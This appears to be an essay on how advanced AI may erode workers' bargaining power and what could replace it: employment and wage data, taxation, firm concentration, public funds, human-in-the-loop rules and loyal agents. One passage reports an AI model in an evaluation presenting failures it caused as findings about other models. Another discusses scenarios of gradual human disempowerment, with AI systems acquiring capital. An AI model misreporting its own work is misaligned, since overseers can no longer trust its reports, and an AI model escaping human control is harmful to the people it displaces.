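The unemployment rate can also stay low because the workforce shrinks. If 96 of 100 people have jobs, unemployment is 4 percent. If two jobs disappear and two people leave the country, 94 of 98 have jobs and unemployment is still about 4 percent. Something like this may have happened recently. UA.News reports that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, and that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025.

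Resignations are a better sign of whether people have an outside option, since most people who quit have found or expect to find something else. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs in September, more than in August, while employers laid off 1.6 million. This is evidence against a general collapse in bargaining power. But a national total can stay high when the job market is bad for programmers and good for nurses, so resignations in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks would be a more useful measure.

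Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are less reliable, though they look more direct. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, and one that has replaced staff with AI may prefer not to mention it. The counts also leave out companies that stop recruiting graduates but lay nobody off. They need to be compared with total layoffs too. If companies blamed AI for 16,000 layoffs a month, that would be 1 percent of the total.

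### Young workers in exposed occupations

If employers need fewer people, hiring should fall before layoffs rise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this pattern in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since it was first reported in August 2025. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

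The 19 percent is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these jobs have disappeared. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, a fall of 11 percent in exposed ones would produce the same figure.

Other studies disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several of them. One uses a government survey of households and finds no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Others suggest that a weaker economy explains the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) challenges the timing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied to such criticisms in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that interest rates affect overall employment but find them a poor explanation for the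 disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

The age pattern supports their case, because a fall in demand for software should hurt experienced programmers too. But a hiring freeze could produce the same pattern, because a company that stops hiring for any reason shuts out newcomers first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI. If the gap between younger and older workers persists after general hiring recovers, a temporary freeze will be a much less convincing explanation.

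### Separating AI from an older trend

The simplest check is to measure the same gap in a period before the technology existed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) does this for wages. It scores each American occupation's exposure to AI and estimates how much more slowly wages grew for each extra point of exposure.

| | Difference in wage growth per point of exposure |
|---|---|
| Recent period | −6.53 percentage points |
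| 2015–2019, before generative AI | −3.86 |
| Change between the periods | −2.68 |

Of the 6.53-point gap in the first row, 59 percent already existed before companies could have used generative AI, so AI can't explain the whole gap. The remaining 2.68 points are not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

Part of the older gap probably exists because exposed occupations tend to pay more, so the same raise in dollars is a smaller percentage of their wages. A raise of 2 dollars an hour is 10 percent for someone who earns 20 dollars an hour but 4 percent for someone who earns 50. Even a significant change between the periods would not prove that AI was the cause, because the pandemic also changed wages. The next step would be to compare occupations that had similar pay and wage growth before 2020 but differ in exposure. If the gap still appeared only after AI arrived,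 and was largest where companies used AI most, AI would be a much more likely cause.

### Whether AI can do the work

Employment and wages show the effects of substitution, but testing AI on real work measures more directly whether it can replace people. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met that standard on any task in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

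The score is the percentage of grading criteria that a model's work meets, not the percentage of the job it can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent in the October round. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing, and it presented these failures as a finding about the models.

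A model can have a high average score and still finish few tasks. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real criteria are not independent, but the pattern suggests that AI could go from failing most tasks to completing most of them over a fairly small range of scores. Employers might then suddenly need far fewer people, after a long period in which little seemed to change.

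The test can also understate the effect on jobs. If a person needs ten hours to do a task but only four to check and repair an AI's attempt, the attempt counts as a failure, yet the person can now finish two and a half times as many tasks. But Epoch used only 11 tasks in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and none resembled nursing or plumbing.

The standard used to judge AI's work also matters. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI produced work that was usable without edits in about 65 percent of tasks in late 2025, but its chance of producing superior work never exceeded 50 percent. Those models are now a year old, but the difference still matters because an employer who needs only adequate work can replace people sooner than one who needs excellent work.

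### How much tax comes from work

A government that gets most of its revenue from people's work has a financial reason to keep them healthy and employed. In recent years, individual income and payroll taxes have supplied more than three quarters of US federal revenue.

This indicator overstates how much tax revenue depends on work, because individual income tax also covers dividends, gains on shares and the profits of many private businesses. When share prices rise, individuals pay more tax, even if wages do not change. A better indicator would separate taxes on pay from taxes on everything else.

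Even that indicator would react slowly. Suppose a government taxes pay at 30 percent and other income at 15 percent. When pay is half of national income, taxes on pay supply two thirds of revenue. Pay must fall to a third of national income before they supply only half. Cuts in taxes on capital can also move the indicator the wrong way. If the government lowers the rate on other income to 5 percent while pay falls from 50 to 40 percent of national income, the share of revenue from taxes on pay rises from 67 to 80 percent. Karabarbounis notes that taxes on capital have fallen around the world, so a stable share is weak evidence that governments still need workers as much as before.

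### Firm size and local decisions

If AI lets headquarters use knowledge that only local managers used to have, we should expect companies to grow and their branches to lose freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collected evidence of both, mostly from American retailing.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Retail spending at companies with fewer than 100 employees | More than 50% (1982) | About 25% (2017) |
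| Retail sales and jobs at businesses with a single location | About a half (1977) | About a third (2007) |
| Retail sales of the four largest companies | Less than 15% (1970s) | More than 40% (2025) |
| Ten largest companies' part of US stock market value | About 19% (2010) | About 38% (2025) |

Across the private sector, the four largest companies' share of sales in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that companies that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, and that heavy spending on software tends to come before gains in market share.

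Most of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it cannot be an effect of current AI. It shows that earlier information technology coincided with centralisation, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. The stock market figure is more recent, but it mostly reflects what investors expect companies to earn and is weak evidence of who makes decisions inside them.

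National concentration can also rise while customers gain more choice. If 100 towns each have one independent shop and the same chain opens a branch in all of them, national concentration rises, but each town now has two shops instead of one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a finding that retailers' expansion into new areas explains most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990. Concentration measured town by town is therefore a better guide to customers' outside options than the national figure.

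Headcount is a poor guide to size, because the companies that invested heavily in technology grew mainly in sales, not staff. Neither headcount nor sales shows how much freedom local managers have. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are useful examples because we know which decisions moved to headquarters. Researchers could survey store managers every year on whether they can change prices, orders and working hours, how often they overrule the system, and whether headquarters then reverses them. If firms grew while their managers kept the same freedom, that would be evidence against the idea that AI is absorbing local knowledge.

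New businesses are the main sign that AI is helping people work without a headquarters. The number of new firms that hire someone or survive for several years is more informative than the number of registrations, because an employee who loses a job and returns as a contractor may also register a business. A fair test of AI's effect would follow companies from before they adopted it and compare them with similar companies that adopted it later. Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would also be misleading, because large companies can afford to adopt new technology first.

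### Signs of cheaper coordination

Agreements that used to be too much trouble, such as 40 households paying a factory to stop polluting, would be a better sign of falling transaction costs than the volume of purchases by AI agents. An agent that renews a subscription adds to that volume without making any new deal possible, while one that finds a much better supplier may leave the final payment to a person. The number of agents is an even worse measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models, and it doesn't show what they would do.

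Comparing profit margins in similar local markets with and without pricing software, as in the study of German petrol stations, can show whether AI is helping sellers to coordinate against their customers. National profits are too broad a measure. American corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, but much of the increase came from technology companies, and higher margins can also come from lower costs.

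The hours of human work behind each unit of output show how much organisations still need people. American businesses outside farming produced 2.3 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with only 0.2 percent more hours of work. That gain in productivity is close to the average of 2.2 percent a year, both since late 2019 and since 1947. A single company can cut its staff per unit of output by hiring contractors, so industry-wide figures are more reliable than those for one firm.

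### Readings that would count against erosion

A claim that the conditions are weakening should say in advance which results would count against it.

| Indicator | Latest value | Reading that would count against erosion |
|---|---|---|
| US labour share | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | A lasting return to 55% or more as AI use grows |
| Resignations and layoffs | 3.4 million and 1.6 million, September 2026 | Resignations stay well above layoffs in exposed occupations |
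| Employment of young workers in exposed occupations | 19% below less exposed peers, June 2026 | The gap closes while AI keeps improving |
| Four largest retailers' sales | More than 40%, 2025 | Small firms regain sales, and their managers set prices and orders |
| Margins where all sellers use pricing software | Almost 40% higher in small German petrol markets | No difference from similar markets without the software |

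Data on pay and resignations become more informative as AI improves. If AI cannot yet do a job, stable pay for that job shows only that employers still need people. If AI can do the job well and cheaply, and pay and resignations do not fall for several years, something other than that need must be protecting workers' bargaining power.

Researchers could follow the pay and job offers of people whose tasks AI has demonstrably taken over, across thousands of workplaces. Epoch is a very small example. It has partly automated making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and in the same month it was advertising design jobs. This proves little, since Epoch is only one organisation and is growing.

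## What could replace a condition that fails

In the farming economy with too little land, a tax on rents kept everyone alive at a wage of zero, but the landowners had no reason to accept it. Proposals for an economy with advanced AI face the same difficulty. Each would replace something people stand to lose, such as income from scarce labour or the protection of many rival centres of power. Someone must still want to keep the replacement once people's work has lost its value, and it must survive even if other countries don't have it.

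### How large a stake people would need

A person who cannot earn a wage could live on income from capital. The stake this takes is

stake = income needed / (return − part of the return reinvested)

The table uses an income of 50,000 dollars a year, a round figure for illustration.

| Yearly return | Part reinvested | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | $1.25 million |
| 10% | None | $500,000 |
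| 10% | 8 points of the 10 | $2.5 million |

In the last row, the economy grows by 8 percent a year and the owner reinvests enough to keep pace with that growth. An owner who spent the whole return would still receive 50,000 dollars, but their share of the economy would shrink.

Few people have anything close to these sums. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public company shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 percent. Suppose a country of 300 million people has shares worth 60 trillion dollars, divided in the same way. A person in the poorest half would own 4,000 dollars' worth on average and receive 160 dollars a year at 4 percent. If the shares were divided equally, each person would own 200,000 dollars' worth and receive 8,000 dollars a year. To pay 50,000 dollars a year,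 equal stakes would have to grow about sixfold, and the poorest half's stakes more than 300-fold. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, typically their own homes, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation.

A government could spread ownership by building up a public fund or by giving people shares directly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend doing this before wages fall, as a kind of insurance. If AI stalls, the shares pay modest returns and people still have their wages. If AI transforms the economy, the returns probably rise as wages become less important. Even a very large fund might cover only part of an income. Norway's fund holds just over 300,000 dollars per person, which would pay about 12,000 dollars a year at 4 percent. A government could also build a fund through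 an equity tax that gives the public part-ownership of AI companies, an idea that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits to Bearer-Friend and Polcz.

Under universal basic capital, each person holds a right to a share of capital income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that people must not be able to buy or sell these holdings. Otherwise people in debt would sell, and ownership would become concentrated again. But a ban on selling also prevents shareholders from giving up their stake in a badly run company.

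Personal shares have an advantage over a public fund, because millions of shareholders would have a direct reason to vote against anyone who tried to take their shares. A leader who controls a fund could spend it on a few supporters, as some rulers have done with oil money. Either arrangement could work in one country alone, since a fund can buy foreign shares and does not drive investors away. The country needs savings to buy the shares, and saving is much easier while people still earn wages.

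### Taxes that still work when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 percent of income, the limit is 46 percent of output. If the labour share falls to 29 percent, the limit is 25 percent, which is about what the United States now collects from all its taxes. Reaching that limit would take a tax rate of about 87 percent on pay.

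They would therefore rely first on taxing consumption. They estimate that a rate of 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. Suppose an owner has 100 dollars and can earn 10 percent by saving it for a year. With this tax, the owner can buy goods worth 73 dollars now or 80 dollars next year, so saving still buys 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that gain to 5 percent and discourage saving. A consumption tax also taxes inherited wealth when heirs spend it.

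A consumption tax raises little from people who hardly spend. In the economy that produces 300, where the owner gets 295 and the worker 5, suppose the owner buys goods worth 15 and reinvests the rest. A tax of 37.5 percent on those purchases raises less than 6, which would lift the worker just above the 10 needed to survive.

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and use most of what it produces for their own purposes. The government then has to tax the capital itself, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent a year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, taking 4 percent leaves it growing by about 15 percent, and people's income from the tax grows at the same rate. If people are less willing to put off consumption,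 the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a government can collect tax from systems that own the whole economy.

Several proposals tax AI more directly. A token tax charges for the output of AI models, measured in small units of text called tokens. *Position* (2026) favours it partly because authorities can audit usage. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to final customers, since taxing businesses' use of AI would distort production. They would mostly leave taxes on compute and robots until the second stage, because those taxes discourage investment.

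Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become less important over time. Once AI software is abundant and can do all essential tasks, chips and robots become the bottleneck, and their owners receive nearly all income. The software's share of income approaches zero, so a token tax would raise almost nothing.

The owners of chips and robots would have good reason to weaken any of these taxes, and could do so without abolishing anything. Growiec and colleagues predict that the owners would lobby for a basic income to grow more slowly than their own earnings. Suppose it starts at 20 percent of output, output grows by 20 percent a year, and the payment grows by 10 percent. After ten years recipients get 2.6 times their original payment, but their share of output has fallen to 8 percent. Since their lives keep improving, they may not resist until they have little influence left.

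Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital itself because they think only redistributing capital would keep power widely spread. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend before they died, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.

### When one country taxes alone

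A country that taxes capital by itself may lose it to other countries. Investors cannot move a factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Capital could also be easier to relocate because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly and robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers.

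Countries can punish tax havens today without much harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States broke Switzerland's banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. The size of a haven's workforce currently limits its economy, but with full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

A single country can safely tax land because land cannot be moved abroad. In the farming economy, a land tax was enough to feed everyone because all income was rent. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources provide no more than about 5 percent of income today, so they think such a tax could not do much to limit inequality. It might still give people enough to live on. If automation multiplied output tenfold and the share stayed at 5 percent, income from natural resources would equal half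 of everything the country produces now.

Another option is to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales within the country, as Growiec and colleagues describe. Moving a factory abroad would not reduce what a company owes. But companies can only sell to people who have money. If wages fell in a country with few AI companies of its own, sales there could fall too, shrinking the fund.

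Such a country might have to depend on gifts. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which American billionaires give 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times for this to reach the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. That could happen within a couple of decades if the economy doubled every year, but the recipients would have no way to insist on the gifts.

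### Whether owners who do nothing stay in control

Trammell and Patel expect property rights to last. They predict that, without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to whichever of their heirs save the most. Others could live well only if governments taxed this wealth and shared the revenue.

Beren Millidge expects a different outcome. His essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who live off an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. They lost that dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence, even though they had seemed well placed to profit from the enormous investment that factories and railways needed.

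Millidge gives several reasons. The fastest growth came from new kinds of capital, mostly in new firms, and owners of old capital found it hard to invest in all those firms. Even today, an index fund holds large public companies and misses most start-ups. Landlords also could not charge factory owners the full value of a site, because only the factory owners knew that value. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses.

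Even small transfers of wealth to AI systems add up. If 1 percent of human-owned capital passes to AI systems in each round of investment, people own 37 percent of the total after 100 rounds. If the economy also grows by 10 percent a round, they are about 5,000 times as rich as when they started. Millidge thinks people's lives could well improve in this way while their control disappears.

The aristocrats lost ground to other people, however. Trammell and Patel agree that new founders have kept old fortunes from taking over, but they expect this to end when the founders are AI systems that somebody owns. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an AI entrepreneur is property or can hold property of its own. If its profits go to an owner, wealth becomes concentrated among a few people, but if it can keep some of what it earns, wealth gradually moves from people to AI systems.

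The law could forbid AI systems from owning anything, but Growiec and colleagues note that they might still act through human "puppets" or outside the law. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AI agents that have their own goals, so that the agents have something to lose by behaving badly. This may well make them safer trading partners, but it also allows the leak that Millidge describes.

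A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, agrees with Millidge and expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. The co-author also disputes the essay's suggestion that ordinary people could keep some power because new technology would let them do great damage. They argue that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state might come to see a large, free population as a danger.

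Owners are also unlikely to defend their position together. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that the aristocracy was never a single class with a shared interest. A landlord who sold a field to a railway company made money, regardless of how the sale affected landlords as a group. An investor could similarly profit by giving an AI manager more freedom than a rival does.

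The historical comparison gives a good reason to doubt that legal ownership is enough to keep people in control. Someone with small stakes in 3,000 companies run by AI systems could not check what any of them was doing, and would have to rely on regulators or an AI adviser. The comparison does not show whether people would lose control, or how fast.

### Requiring a person to decide

Millidge proposes preventing AI systems from becoming independent. He would allow agents that carry out limited tasks, but not ones that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight. He suggests that the law could require a person to take part in a system's decisions (a "human in the loop"), or at least require that people can audit and control the system.

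If AI removes the practical need for people's cooperation, a law can still require their agreement. If a police operation must have the agreement of 100 officers, some of them may refuse an unlawful order. But the rule works only if they have time to judge. An official with an eight-hour day can spend ten minutes on each of 48 cases. If an AI system prepares 4,800 cases a day, the same official has six seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them unread. The state would need 100 officials to give each case ten minutes.

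That expense gives governments and companies a reason to weaken the rule, and the reason gets stronger as AI becomes faster and more accurate. The officials would resist to keep their jobs, and citizens might join them to keep the protection. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that it makes sense to tie payments to work only if the work has benefits that people overlook, such as greater political stability. Being able to refuse an order is one such benefit, but most office work doesn't provide it.

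One country could keep human judges, prison governors and election officials without losing much trade, because their work isn't traded internationally. It would be much harder to require human approval in factories that compete with foreign ones, and hardest in an army whose rivals respond in milliseconds. Requiring human approval is therefore most practical when a state uses power over its own citizens, which is also where human refusal has mattered most.

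### Breaking up firms and spreading technology

Competition policy is meant to preserve rival centres of power. Goldstein and Salib point out that democracies can break up companies that grow too strong, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Smaller firms are a reliable source of support for this policy, since they want access to the market and can pay for lawyers even if no one needs human workers.

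Breaking up a company does not spread its ownership, though. If 10,000 people own an AI company and a court splits it into ten, the same 10,000 people own all ten. Prices may fall, which would help a worker with an income of 5 a little but would not help someone with no income to spend.

Data portability, the right to take one's records to another provider, makes it easier for customers to leave. A café that can move its sales history to another provider's system can more easily refuse a price rise. Vitalik Buterin, who fears that automation removes old limits on concentrated power, wants governments to go further and force technology to spread. He points to common standards, such as the European Union's rule on phone chargers, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are and supports tools that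 connect to a dominant company's products without its permission.

Some of these measures depend on the condition they are supposed to replace. For example, letting employees change jobs spreads know-how only while employees have it. If AI systems do the work, a company's knowledge stays in its software, and the law would have to make the company share it directly.

A government with a large market can impose common standards on its own, because foreign companies will usually comply rather than lose access to its customers. Acting alone to break up a leading AI company is riskier if size helps the company compete, since a rival country might keep its own large company intact.

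Anyone can download and run an open model, and access to it doesn't depend on the developer's continuing goodwill because nobody can recall every copy. Open models would help a café owner manage without a chain's headquarters, which in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model strengthens the case for local ownership. But if Growiec and colleagues are right that income will go to chips and robots, open models give away the part of the economy that will earn the least. A person with a free model would still need computing capacity to use it. Developers could also stop releasing new models, so lasting access is assured only for those already released.

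### Agents bound to act for their users

People who cannot follow an AI economy would need a loyal agent to follow it for them. The law could require AI agents to put their users' interests first, as it requires lawyers to do for their clients. Such agents would partly replace the knowledge and bargaining skill that people once had to supply themselves.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes agents that learn what a person wants, negotiate through a neutral system, and return with a proposal and an explanation of its trade-offs. Such agents could also help citizens examine what their government does without exposing confidential records. Forethought warns that no one has yet solved the problem of making these systems serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the moment, and that the security needed for high-stakes deals does not yet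 exist. Forethought would start with small matters, such as office temperature.

Competing providers would have a reason to offer loyal agents as long as users could pay and could tell loyalty from flattery. A country could also impose a duty of loyalty on agents sold to its residents without other countries' agreement. But an agent whose user owns nothing has little to bargain with, so loyal agents can only protect a stake or a vote that people already have.

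### Whether liberal institutions could adapt again

Goldstein and Salib think most of the necessary tools already exist. They argue that markets under democratic government remain the best way to manage even a far future with advanced AI. They accept that these institutions may need radical updating, but see no reason to replace them. On their account, liberal societies escaped the crisis Marx predicted partly because markets kept finding new uses for people and resources. Nobody in Marx's time could have foreseen that a coal miner's successors would include ultrasound technicians. The other reason is that voters could remove governments that failed them. Voters don't have to know the best policy to do this, as long as they can tell that things are going badly.

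Some parts of this recovery depended more than others on workers being needed. The rise in wages depended on it almost entirely. Trammell and Patel explain that a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners built up capital, labour became more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports this picture of the American economy. The ultrasound technician's job also depended on somebody needing a person to do it.

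Goldstein and Salib note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, although both began with enormous advantages. New inventions and rival firms can still displace a dominant company when machines do the work. In the past, though, the rivals often had new founders, who became rich in place of the old ones. If AI systems start the new firms, today's owners could own those too.

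The welfare state is the part most likely to survive. Voters wanted it and could vote for it, and Goldstein and Salib expect far more people to want redistribution if AI takes most jobs. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier to justify, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people see inherited fortunes as less deserved than wages. But *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that democracies also redistribute for geopolitical reasons, because national power depends on a strong economy. With advanced AI, people could still vote for redistribution, but this geopolitical motive would weaken because a strong economy would no longer need healthy and educated workers.

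The reforms were also slow. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, modern income tax in the early twentieth, wider taxes on estates and wealth in the middle of the century, and value added tax after that. Each responded to a major change in the economy, sometimes late. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year delay, and whoever owned the gains could use them to resist reform. Workers in the industrial countries could strike while they waited for better laws. People would have to win most of these replacements before they lost the power to strike, or rely on their votes alone.
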